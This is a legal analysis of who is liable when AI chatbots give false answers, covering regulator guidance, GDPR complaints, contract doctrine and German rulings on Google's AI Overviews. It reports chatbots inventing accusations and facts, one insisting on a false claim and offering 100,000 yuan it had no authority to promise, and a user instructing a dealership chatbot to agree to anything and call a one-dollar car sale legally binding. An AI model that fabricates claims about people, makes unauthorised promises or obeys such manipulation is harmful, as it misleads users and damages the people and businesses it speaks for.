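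The draft would probably not stop the states from acting either. The FTC argues that federal law overrides state laws such as Colorado's AI act where they conflict with the federal rules. Texas's consumer statute and Pennsylvania's medical licensing rules do not seem to conflict with the federal ban on deception, because a law that bans false statements does not force anyone to alter a true one. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) finds that the agency made no serious argument for overriding state AI laws. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general filed comments.

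### Guidance for companies that use chatbots

In a June 2023 report, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer finance, warned banks that they could break the law if their chatbots gave inaccurate information about a financial product or failed to recognise that a customer was invoking a legal right, such as the right to dispute a charge. The report was never binding, and it is now mainly of historical interest because the bureau's new leadership withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025 and cut back enforcement. The statutes it described still apply to banks.

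Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on March 9, 2026. In it, the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. The guidance covers software that answers customers' questions and software that processes refunds.

The CMA advises operators to test an agent before launch, have an experienced person regularly review its exchanges with customers, and correct problems quickly. One of its examples is an agent that overlooks the company's extended returns policy when deciding on a refund. A judge deciding what reasonable care requires of an operator could start from this list.

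It is less clear whether a company that follows the advice can still break the law. The CMA warns that businesses *may* break the law if they fail to train an agent properly or act too slowly, which sounds like a duty of care. But it also tells them that they will ultimately be responsible if the agent does something illegal. The second statement is probably closer to the basic rule, and the company's precautions probably affect whether the CMA acts and how large a fine it imposes.

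Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide consumer cases itself without going to court. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order compensation. Its guidance on AI agents is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), and the CMA is not known to have fined anyone over a chatbot's false answer.

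### The duty to keep personal data accurate

People can also use the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to challenge a chatbot's false statements about them. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, and the company that controls the data must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. A false refund rule is not personal data, so this requirement would not have helped Moffatt.

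The Austrian privacy group noyb filed its first complaint against OpenAI in April 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block the answer only by also blocking other information about him. The Austrian authority tried to settle the matter, then passed it to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the Irish authority moved the case to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025.

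The second complaint concerned a much more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. noyb (2025) told the Norwegian authority that Holmen had complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine.

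OpenAI said publicly that it was working to reduce hallucinations and that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which had since gained web search. The group accepted that search might make the same answer less likely. It also argued that OpenAI, by warning that output may be inaccurate, had in essence admitted that it could not comply with the law. That argument goes too far, because the regulation requires reasonable steps and does not guarantee that every answer will be correct. But a warning does not satisfy the accuracy requirement either. A taskforce of European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that telling users about errors was helpful but not enough.

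Neither complaint is known to have led to a decision. The Irish authority had taken over the Holmen case by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing.

Italy's data protection authority went further and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* explains that Ireland had become responsible for regulating OpenAI while the Italian case was still open, so Italy no longer had the power to decide it. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land lists violations including an unreported data breach and the lack of age checks, but not inaccurate answers, so the fine would have done little for someone like Holmen even if the court had upheld it.

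### What a regulator can add to a private claim

A regulator's greatest advantage over a customer like Moffatt is access to evidence. The FTC can demand documents before it sues, including test results and earlier complaints. Regulators can also act before anyone has lost money, as Pennsylvania did when its own investigator talked to Emilie. In Utah, a company facing the state's consumer protection division cannot defend itself by blaming the AI.

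An order resulting from a regulator's action can protect everyone who uses the chatbot. But most of the American cases have ended in settlements, which do not bind other companies and leave the legal questions undecided. Settlement terms also reflect what each company was willing to accept, so those imposed on DoNotPay or Pieces are not requirements for every operator.

No American or British regulator is known to have penalised a company simply because its customer-service chatbot misstated a price or refund rule. Such errors usually cost each customer little, and a company can correct one quickly after a complaint, so regulators have little reason to assign their limited staff to them. Customers cannot enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act themselves, but they can sue under many state consumer laws, including the Texas statute used against Pieces. Someone who wants a promised refund will usually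 have to bring their own claim.

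## Whether a company is bound by what its chatbot promises

A customer who sues in contract for the refund a chatbot described does not have to prove that the company was careless, because a company must keep its contracts even if it tested its chatbot thoroughly. The customer must still prove that a contract existed, which is difficult. A user in Hangzhou, China, sued after a chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan, and he got nothing.

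### Promises and statements of fact

A statement of fact is true or false when the customer reads it, whereas a promise commits someone to do something later. If a chatbot writes that an airline's policy allows refunds after travel, that is a statement about the policy, but if it writes that the airline will refund a customer $200 once she sends in a form, that looks like a promise.

Whether the customer's claim is in tort or contract can change how much she recovers. Suppose she pays $500 for a ticket because the airline's chatbot promised her a $200 refund, and a rival airline would have sold her the same trip for $450. She recovers the $50 she overpaid if her claim is in tort, but the promised $200 if it is in contract.

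Help-desk answers can often be read as either information or an offer. The chatbot's answer in the Air Canada case purported to describe an existing rule, but a passenger could also have read it as an offer to reduce the price of a ticket bought that day. The tribunal treated it as information and never decided whether it was also a term of the contract.

### What turns an answer into a contract

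A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. An offer is a proposal definite enough for the other person to accept by saying yes. A chatbot that writes "our SUVs start at $40,000" has probably not made an offer, because it has not identified a particular car or proposed to sell it. Common-law countries also require each side to give or promise something in return, which a buyer does by paying.

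The parties must intend to be bound, but judges assess intention by what a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood, not by what anyone at the company was thinking. A company can therefore be bound by a chatbot's answer that no employee thought about, which weakens the autonomy argument.

Judges applied this approach to machines long before language models existed. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal drew on two English cases. In 1971, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money. In 2007, a judge held that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued automatically, even if the insurers did not yet know about them.

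The insurers had, however, fixed the terms and conditions of acceptance in advance, while a language model can produce terms that nobody fixed. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, an Australian law firm's analysis, asks whether attributing such terms to the person using the system stretches the idea of intention too far. It quotes the scholar L.H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intent for a contractual promise. That is a reasonable worry about a company's private instructions, but outward appearance counts, and a retail customer sees the company's own help desk quoting a price, not the instructions behind it.

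Apparent authority, which binds a company to what its apparent spokesperson says, leads to a similar result. Strictly, the doctrine concerns legal agents, and a chatbot is not one, so a court would apply it by analogy. The analogy is useful mainly because it limits which promises bind the company. Customers can expect a sales assistant to have the authority to quote a discount, but not to give away the stock.

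A customer also cannot accept an offer they know is a mistake, which lawyers call "snapping up". In *Hartog v. Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers quoted a price for hare skins by the pound when they meant by the piece, and the judge held that the buyer could not reasonably have thought they meant this. In *Digilandmall*, a Singapore case from 2005, a website priced laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854. Six buyers ordered 1,606 printers, and the seller did not have to deliver them.

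The mistake normally has to concern a term of the contract, such as the price. A seller who was wrong only about the background to the deal is usually still bound by the contract. The Singapore judges cited *Smith v. Hughes* (1871), where a racehorse trainer had bought new oats believing they were old. That belief did not release him, even if the farmer knew of it, unless the farmer also knew that the trainer thought the contract was for old oats.

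### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

On June 29, 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about admissions at a Chinese university while helping with a sibling's application, according to Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*. The chatbot gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan, about US$14,400, if it was wrong. After Liang pasted in admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes.

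浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a detailed report in a Chinese legal newspaper, gives that sequence. Li describes the error as a wrong location for a main campus, but the newspaper and Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* both report that the chatbot made the campus up.

Liang took the chatbot's advice and sued the company that had built and operated it. He claimed 9,999 yuan, a tenth of the promised sum, perhaps because Chinese court fees are lowest for claims of up to 10,000 yuan. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the chatbot had promised compensation. The company answered that the chatbot's words were not a declaration of the company's intention, that it had taken proper care and that Liang had lost nothing.

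The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The ruling dates from December 2025, since the court announced on December 29 that the judgment had taken effect, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an account by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, misdates the ruling to January 2026, when most of the press coverage appeared. The court had not published the judgment by February 2026.

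### Why the company did not owe the money

Under Chinese law, a promise binds someone only if it is their declaration of intent, meaning an expression of their will to be legally bound. According to 浙江法治报, the court gave four reasons why the chatbot's promise was not the company's declaration. First, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot declare an intention of its own or serve as the company's messenger, agent or representative. Second, the company had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate such an intention. Third, Liang had no good reason, based on common understanding or business custom, to rely on a randomly generated promise. Fourth, nothing showed that the company had outwardly agreed to be bound by what its chatbot generated.

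The autonomy argument therefore succeeded in Hangzhou but failed in Hamm a few months later. The two courts were answering different legal questions. The German ban on misleading practices requires only conduct by the business, and putting a chatbot on a website is conduct. A contract requires an intention to be bound by particular terms, and running a chatbot does not obviously show an intention to pay a particular user 100,000 yuan.

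The court's first two reasons are less persuasive than they look. A ticket machine is not a legal person either, yet its owner has to honour the tickets it issues. And if a company were bound only by terms it had deliberately programmed, it could disown every hallucination, including a wrong price quoted by its sales chatbot.

The other two reasons are better, and an English or Canadian judge could have given them too. A general assistant answers questions about cooking, homework and universities, and nothing about it suggests that its operator has authorised it to settle disputes or hand out compensation. Such assistants also make empty offers easily. Sixth Tone reports that an AI offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for the rights to his poetry and gave him a date for signing the contract.

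Companies can bind themselves to unusual promises if they make them seriously. In 1892 the English Court of Appeal ordered the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company to pay £100 to a woman who had used its product as directed and still caught influenza. The company had advertised this reward and said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. If the Hangzhou company had advertised a 100,000-yuan accuracy guarantee, Liang would have had a credible claim.

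### Fault, loss and the three duties

Liang also argued that the false information had harmed him. The court classified generative AI as a service rather than a product, so it applied the ordinary fault rule in Article 1165(1) of China's Civil Code. Under product liability, Liang would not have had to prove fault.

The court gave several reasons for this choice. A general chatbot has no specific purpose against which an inspector could measure its quality. Its answers are not usually dangerous in themselves, and the provider has limited ability to foresee or control them individually. The court also feared that liability without fault would overburden providers and hold back the industry.

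To decide whether the company was at fault, the court divided a provider's duties into three. The first is to review strictly for toxic, harmful or illegal content. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, comments in 浙江法治报 that this is a duty to achieve a result, so a provider is at fault if its system generates such content. The second is to tell users prominently that answers may be wrong. The third is to make answers accurate, but for this the provider only has to take reasonable measures, such as technical safeguards that are standard in the industry.

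The company met the second duty with notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It met the third by using retrieval-augmented generation and other safeguards. CTILS adds that the court would expect more from services in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

The finding on warnings is open to some doubt because the two accounts of it differ. According to the newspaper, the second duty includes an immediate warning when the user has a major interest at stake, which could well cover a university application. According to CTILS, the extra warning is for professional questions about personal or property safety, which would exclude Liang's question. Without the judgment, it is hard to tell which account is right.

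Liang would have lost even if the company had been at fault. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the information and pursuing the dispute, but offered no evidence of any loss. The court also found that the false answer had not influenced the application, which is unsurprising because he had noticed the error during the conversation.

The concern about innovation has since become national policy. On September 7, 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that makes ordinary fault liability the general rule for harm caused by AI (Zhao, *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*). The guidance does not create new law, but it carries considerable authority with lower courts. Under it, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, and how far those involved could foresee and control the risk. People and companies, not the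 AI, are responsible, and they cannot escape responsibility merely because AI generated the harmful content.

A judge who heads one of the Hangzhou court's divisions defended the fault rule in a comment printed with the newspaper's report. Each output is a unique response to an open-ended request, the judge wrote, and strict liability at this stage could have a chilling effect. This argument is fair when applied to a general assistant, whose provider cannot check every fact about every university, but much weaker when applied to an airline's or a clinic's chatbot, which only has to describe one business.

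### Why Air Canada paid and the Hangzhou company did not

Both decisions deny the chatbot any legal standing of its own, so that point cannot explain why only one company had to pay. The cases differed in several other ways:

| | Air Canada | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's role | Help desk for the airline's customers | General assistant |
| False answer | The airline's own refund rule | A campus of an unrelated university |
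| What the chatbot offered | A refund under an existing policy | 100,000 yuan if it was wrong |
| Loss | C$650.88 awarded | None proved |
| Warnings | None mentioned in the decision | In three places |
| Evidence of care | None | Retrieval and other safeguards |

Liang's lack of a loss is enough to explain why his tort claim failed, and a Canadian tribunal would have rejected that claim for the same reason. The lack of a loss does not explain why his claim on the promise failed, because someone owed 100,000 yuan under a contract does not have to show that the false answer caused them any loss.

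The chatbot's role mattered more in these cases than whether it made a promise or only gave information. Liang lost despite having an explicit promise, which ought to help a claimant, while Moffatt won with only a description of a policy. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about its fares and rules, and the false answer was about those fares and rules. The Hangzhou company had not offered its chatbot as a way of claiming compensation.

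The Hangzhou company's warnings helped it show that it had taken care, and made it harder for Liang to say he had reasonably believed the promise. The company also explained what it had done to make the answers more reliable, whereas Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about its chatbot.

In the Chinese case, even if Liang's sibling had missed a deadline and lost money because of the false answer, the company would still not have been at fault on the court's findings. If the university's own admissions chatbot had invented the campus, the case would have looked much more like Air Canada's. The Hangzhou court did not have to decide such a case, and its reasoning about general assistants should not be extended to it. A Chinese judge could also look at a new national standard on how human and automated customer service should work together, which took effect on September 1, 2026, according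 to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to Customer Service in China*.

### Rules for contracts that no human reads

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, addresses part of this problem. Under section 14, an "electronic agent" (a program that acts without human review) can form a contract with a person or another program, even if nobody at the company knew about it. E-SIGN, a federal statute from 2000, has a similar rule, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

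These statutes prevent a company from escaping a contract merely because no employee read the conversation. Ordinary contract law still determines whether a particular answer was an offer and whether the customer knew it was a mistake. The 1999 act's rule on errors protects individuals who make a mistake when dealing with a program and have no chance to correct it. The act has no equivalent rule for a company whose program makes the mistake.

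In July 2024, the United Nations commission on trade law adopted a more recent set of rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it has published with a guide for legislatures (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a country enacts it. It expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently to the same input, as language models do.

Under article 5, a contract is not invalid just because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to perform them, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attribution. That person cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. According to the guide, a court should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated and who benefited.

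An airline whose chatbot sells tickets would clearly be the user under article 7, but it is less obvious that a company offering a general assistant would be. The Hangzhou company provided its system for other people to use and did not use it to make agreements about compensation, so it could argue that it was not using the system "for that purpose". The model law might therefore have led to the same result as the Hangzhou court reached, without the court's broader suggestion that a company is bound only by promises it programmed.

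Article 8, which is optional, covers automated actions that the system's user could not reasonably have expected. The other party may not rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A company therefore cannot cancel a contract just because its chatbot did something unexpected, if the customer had no reason to notice anything odd.

Businesses that deal with each other regularly can agree on their own rule for unexpected outputs. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms on automated contracting for such businesses (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026). A customer using a company's chatbot normally has no chance to negotiate such terms.

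### *Quoine v. B2C2* and the programmer's knowledge

The rule on obvious mistakes is hard to apply when both sides are programs, as the Singapore case shows. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders on it. In April 2017, after changing some passwords, it forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, and the exchange ran short of orders. B2C2, a trading firm, also used automated software on the exchange. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that the software would keep working if there were too few other orders to calculate a price from.

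The exchange's system then flagged two customers who had traded with borrowed money as at risk of not being able to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was now B2C2's fallback price. They paid roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092.5 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.4 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

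B2C2 won that claim. The Singapore Court of Appeal held by a majority that the programs had made valid contracts although no human knew of them at the time. Nobody at B2C2 could have noticed the buyers' mistake as it happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer, Boonen, had known. It asked whether he had expected that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the fallback price, and had set the price to exploit such a mistake. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that he had set it mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

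The relevant period ran from when the program was written until the contract was made. A trader who discovers a counterparty's error and leaves the program running to profit from it can therefore lose the contract. As a separate reason for upholding the trades, the majority found that the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

Lord Mance dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he thought a court could set the contract aside if the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person. His test would probably be more useful for language models, because the majority's test depends on software being deterministic. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, so a court can infer something about the result from what the programmer intended. Someone who writes standing instructions for a chatbot, however,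 may have no idea what it will say about a particular car.

Most disputes over a company's chatbot are easier to decide than *Quoine* because one side is human. When the company says its chatbot made a mistake, the court must decide whether the customer knew. It can look at what the customer typed, unless the customer used an AI agent to bargain.

### A car for one dollar, and the same car at 10% off

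In December 2023 a man told the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then asked to buy a Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. The chatbot agreed and called the offer legally binding. He did not get the car, and he is not known to have sued.

Suppose the car's list price was $60,000 and the customer had sued. The chatbot's answer named a car and a price, so it looked like a complete agreement, but the price was 60,000 times too low. In *Digilandmall* the printers were about 58 times too cheap, and that was enough to show that the buyers knew the price was a mistake. The customer here had also dictated the chatbot's answer himself, so he could hardly claim he thought the dealer meant it. The dealer would win without having to argue that the chatbot was a separate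 entity or had acted autonomously.

The dealer might have more trouble under Article 8 of the model law, because it would have to show that it could not reasonably have expected the chatbot's answer. Since this incident became famous, dealers have had every reason to know that people try such tricks. The article does not displace the ordinary law of mistake, so the dealer could still rely on that.

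Suppose another customer asks the same chatbot whether the dealer can lower the price. It replies that the dealer will take 10% off this car for anyone who orders today. The customer orders at $54,000 and pays a deposit. Car dealers often give discounts of this size, and the customer did not manipulate the answer. The chatbot's reply is an offer under the outward-appearance test, and the customer has accepted it, even though no manager approved the discount.

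If the dealer refuses to deliver and the customer has to pay $60,000 for the same car elsewhere, the damages are $6,000, or $3,000 if another dealer sells it for $57,000. The customer would probably recover much less for negligent misrepresentation, perhaps only the cost of a wasted trip to the showroom, because without the false answer there would have been no discount to lose.

The dealer probably could not avoid honoring the discount by explaining that it came from last month's promotion, which was still in the chatbot's document store. The customer had no reason to know that the promotion had ended, and a mistake about why a seller offers a price is different from a mistake about the price itself.

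The dealer would have a better defence if the chatbot had said that a manager must confirm the price, because its answer would then have been only an invitation to negotiate. American law may also require a signed record for a sale of goods at $500 or more, and it is debatable whether a chat transcript with the dealer's name on it counts as signed. Accepting the deposit would usually remove that problem. The one-dollar sale would not have needed a signed record because its price was below $500.

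Between these two prices, the result is harder to predict. At half price, $30,000, a reasonable buyer would wonder whether the car was damaged or the answer was wrong. A court would look at whether the customer had asked about either possibility or had hurried to order before anyone noticed. A customer who gets such an offer would be safer asking an employee to confirm it in writing, since the dealer could then no longer blame the chatbot.

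## False statements about other people and companies: the German decisions

Unlike a customer who sues over a chatbot's promise, a person about whom an AI system invents an accusation may never have used the system. In August 2026 a colleague told a German professor of medicine that searching for his name in AI Mode, the part of Google's search engine where AI answers questions in full sentences, produced an answer that attributed another man's criminal conviction to him. The professor had not relied on the answer or lost money by believing it, so neither negligent misrepresentation nor contract law could help him.

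In Germany, a person or company suing over a false statement relies on the right of personality. Under sections 823 and 1004 of the Civil Code, a court can order whoever is responsible for an unlawful statement to stop making it, even if they were not careless. The claimant must be recognisable in the text. Claimants normally have to accept a true statement of fact, but not a false one that damages their reputation. The law gives opinions more protection because nobody can prove them true or false.

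### Speakers and intermediaries

In German law, an "interferer" is someone whom a court can order to stop a violation. A direct interferer causes the violation by its own conduct, as a newspaper does when it prints a false accusation, and is liable as soon as it does so. An indirect interferer contributes to someone else's violation, as a search engine may do when it links to the newspaper's website. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* that German courts have long treated ordinary search engines as indirect interferers, liable only after someone has notified them of an obvious violation. The courts no longer use this category for unfair commercial conduct, as in the Hamm clinic case, but still use it for personality rights.

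A company can also become a direct interferer by adopting other people's content as its own. The Federal Court of Justice asks whether a sensible average user, looking at everything on the page, would conclude that the company has accepted responsibility for the content. It has told the lower courts to be cautious about reaching that conclusion.

### Two publishers and the word "scam"

The leading case is LG München I's judgment of May 28, 2026. One claimant was a publishing house with 12 imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other was its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. When a user typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam").

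On January 20 and 26, 2026, this search produced AI Overviews that began with "Yes". The second continued, in PPC Land's translation, "there are indications of scams and dubious practices". The overviews listed supposed features of the scam, such as subscription traps and bills for phone calls that never took place, and included advice on what to do about it.

The accusations seem to have come from confusing the publishers with other companies. The source at the top of both overviews was a law firm's warning about a different business, which did not mention the publishers. According to PPC Land, the German publishers' and booksellers' association supplied an affidavit stating that the publishers had no connection with the companies named in the overviews. Google offered no substantial evidence against it.

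The publishers' lawyer sent Google a letter on February 2, by e-mail as well. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that e-mail address and referred the lawyer to an online form. The publishers complained again through the form, but on February 10 the search still produced a similar text. Google asked for more information on February 24. By the time of the judgment, the search was producing different overviews containing a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context.

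### Why the court treated the overviews as Google's own statements

Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer, because its search engine automatically displays other people's information. It added that neither complaint showed an obvious violation, because Google could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other companies.

The court replied that the overviews did much more than display search results. They presented the results in their own words and under their own headings, answered the user's question with "Yes" and gave advice. None of the linked websites had arranged the material in this way. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms, so Google was responsible for the result.

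The court gave even more weight to the fact that some of the claims were not in any source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of frequently switching between the names in question, and nobody had made these claims before Google's AI generated them.

The publishers would also have had no remedy if Google had been only an intermediary. They could not sue the websites, because the websites had never accused them of anything. Google would have had to act only if the violation was obvious, and it often takes some research to discover that a connection between two companies is false.

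The argument about wording covers far more cases than the other two. Every summary uses its own words, so a summary that accurately repeated a newspaper's accusation would also be Google's statement. But there the claim would have a source, and the victim could sue the newspaper.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, doubts whether wording should matter so much. It points out that search engines have always ranked and organised information automatically, and that natural-language text may be only a further step. But unlike a ranked list of links, a sentence beginning with "Yes" can state that a publisher runs a scam. The argument is more persuasive when an overview attributes an accusation to the website that made it.

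The court also applied its reasoning to claims that may have had a source, so the judgment is not limited to hallucinations. Google produced customer reviews complaining about unjustified reminders and poor service, and argued that parts of the overviews rested on them. The court held that Google had adopted these complaints, at least to the extent that it had used them to formulate its own statements, in words that no reviewer had written. This is reasonable for an accusation presented as fact, since a newspaper that turned anonymous reviews into a factual report would also be responsible for the report.

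The court also held that the liability exemption in the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, did not apply to Google's own statements. The exemption protects companies that store other people's content until they learn that it is illegal, whereas the American immunity for third-party content can continue after notice. The court added that even when the exemption applies, the act allows courts to order a company to end a violation.

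### The search-engine and autocomplete precedents

Google relied on two rulings of the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018 the court held that a search engine need not check websites before linking to them. It reasoned that a general duty to check would threaten the existence of search engines, and that people could not make sensible use of the internet without them. A search engine also has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it finds, so it usually cannot investigate whether an accusation is true.

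LG München I replied that an overview may be convenient, but people can find their way around the internet with links alone. Google can also compare an overview with the pages on which it is based without contacting their authors.

Such a comparison would have shown that the law firm's article did not mention the publishers, but it would not show whether an unhappy customer's review was true. Google knows no more about that than it did in 2018. The court's answer is therefore more convincing for invented claims than for claims repeated from a source.

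The autocomplete ruling of 2013 was the better precedent for Google because it concerned words that Google's own software had put together. The Federal Court accepted that the suggestions were Google's own content, but required Google to act only once it knew of a possible violation. LG München I distinguished the case, reasoning that autocomplete suggests a question while an overview gives an answer. That difference is real, since a user who sees "scam" as a suggestion learns only that it might be worth searching for. But it does not fully explain why Google should have to prevent a false answer before anyone complains if it did not have to prevent a damaging suggestion.

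The court said one might consider requiring Google to check an overview only after a complaint, but it did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. The only limit it rejected was restricting the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker suggests that this part of the judgment may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement the overview was. A company that receives a plausible complaint would have to investigate it and could not just reply that the error was not obvious.

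At the hearing Google also said that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search engines. The court rejected this because Google had not explained it or provided evidence for it.

### Readers who could have followed the links

Google argued that sensible users see the links, understand that the information comes from other websites and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check the overview, but held that this does not normally excuse a false statement.

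The court compared the AI Overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts have long recognised that many people read only the headlines, so a publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview also made sense by itself. It contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The court added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the linked pages.

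The argument that users should check what a chatbot tells them is weaker here than it was against Jake Moffatt. He could have opened the link in the chatbot's message, but the publishers could not make other people open one. If a potential subscriber reads the overview and goes to another publisher, that person's carelessness is no reason to deny the publishers a remedy.

### What the publishers won and lost

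The parent company asked the court to ban ten assertions and won on eight.

| Assertion about the publisher | The court's view | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| It engages in scams or dubious practices, or is known for them | Opinion based on a false fact | Yes |
| It has connections with certain other companies | False statement of fact | Yes |
| It lures customers into subscription traps | Opinion without a factual basis | Yes |
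| It bills customers on the basis of telephone calls that never took place | False statement of fact | Yes |
| It demands payment from customers who have already paid | Damaging statement that Google could not support | Yes |
| It keeps changing names and web addresses to make itself hard to identify | Damaging statement that Google could not support | Yes |
| It does not unlock digital content that customers have paid for | Damaging statement that Google could not support | Yes |
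| Nobody can reach it by telephone, and it ignores letters | Damaging statement that Google could not support | Yes |
| It works with a debt collection business | Not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it | No |
| It sells subscriptions and collects debts in a dubious way | Not in either overview | No |

The subsidiary won on seven of nine, because the assertion about telephone calls did not concern it.

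The burden of proof decided several of these points. Claimants normally have to prove that a statement is false, but German law requires the person who made a factual statement to prove it true if it seriously damages someone's reputation. Google could not do this with reviews by unknown customers. Working with a debt collector is an ordinary business practice, so the burden stayed with the publishers, and their affidavit did not address this. The last assertion in the table was a conclusion that readers might draw, and the court would not ban an opinion that Google had not expressed.

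Google could also invoke freedom of opinion, but the court gave this little weight. It reasoned that an AI-generated opinion results from an algorithm and does not express anyone's conviction, so offering it is mainly a business activity. A company that calls its AI's answer a mere opinion should therefore expect less protection than a human critic would get.

Google had to pay 80% of both the court costs and the publishers' legal costs, and each publisher had to pay 10% of the court costs. This split roughly matches the result, since the publishers won 15 of their 19 requests. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order, which the court refused to limit to Germany.

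The overviews had changed before the judgment, but this did not help Google. As in the Hamm case, the company had not signed a promise backed by a penalty, and it could not rule out that its system would generate the same accusations again.

### The Berlin perfume case

On June 1, 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin regional court LG Berlin II (2026) rejected an application against Google over AI Overviews and AI Mode. The claimant belonged to a perfume group and sold well-known brands through selected dealers. When users asked for the "scent twins" of one of these perfumes, Google's AI listed cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. For some searches, Google showed advertisements for the perfumes and their imitations directly above the overview. The claimant alleged trademark infringement and unfair competition.

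EU trademark law prohibits certain uses of a protected name, but the defendant must be the one using it. It must play an active part in the use, control it, and use the name in its own commercial communication. In 2010 the EU Court of Justice held that Google did not use trademarks merely by letting advertisers pay to book them as keywords. In 2022, in a case about Louboutin shoes on Amazon, the court held that an online marketplace may itself be using a trademark if customers could think that the marketplace is selling the goods.

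Applying these rules, LG Berlin II found that a normally informed and reasonably attentive user recognises the AI texts as merely "a new search result format". In the court's view, the links, excerpts and preview pictures show the user that the AI is summarising other websites. Google does not have to distance itself from the content, because nobody expects a search engine to write its own content. The court also found that a user would not think Google had a business connection with the perfumes.

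The court also found that Google had no decisive influence on the answers. The deciding factors were which information other people had published and whether it matched the user's question. The claimant had not shown that Google's AI gave priority to websites belonging to Google's advertisers.

The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume seller are not competitors. Sellers of imitations might gain customers, but the court considered this a side effect of the search function. Google received no payment for the links in the AI texts, and the paid advertisements were not part of those texts.

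The finding on influence is the weakest part of the judgment. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* objects that the provider chooses the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers are structured and displayed. The objection also fits the court's own legal test, under which control matters because only someone who can end the use of a trademark can obey an order to end it. Google could presumably filter a brand name out of its AI answers, as the Hamm clinic filtered out a specialist title.

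LG Berlin II's finding on how users see the texts is stronger, and it was enough to decide the trademark claim. A newspaper that reports which imitations smell like a famous perfume is not advertising its own perfume, even though it wrote every word of the report. The court could therefore have rejected the claim without calling the AI texts a search result format.

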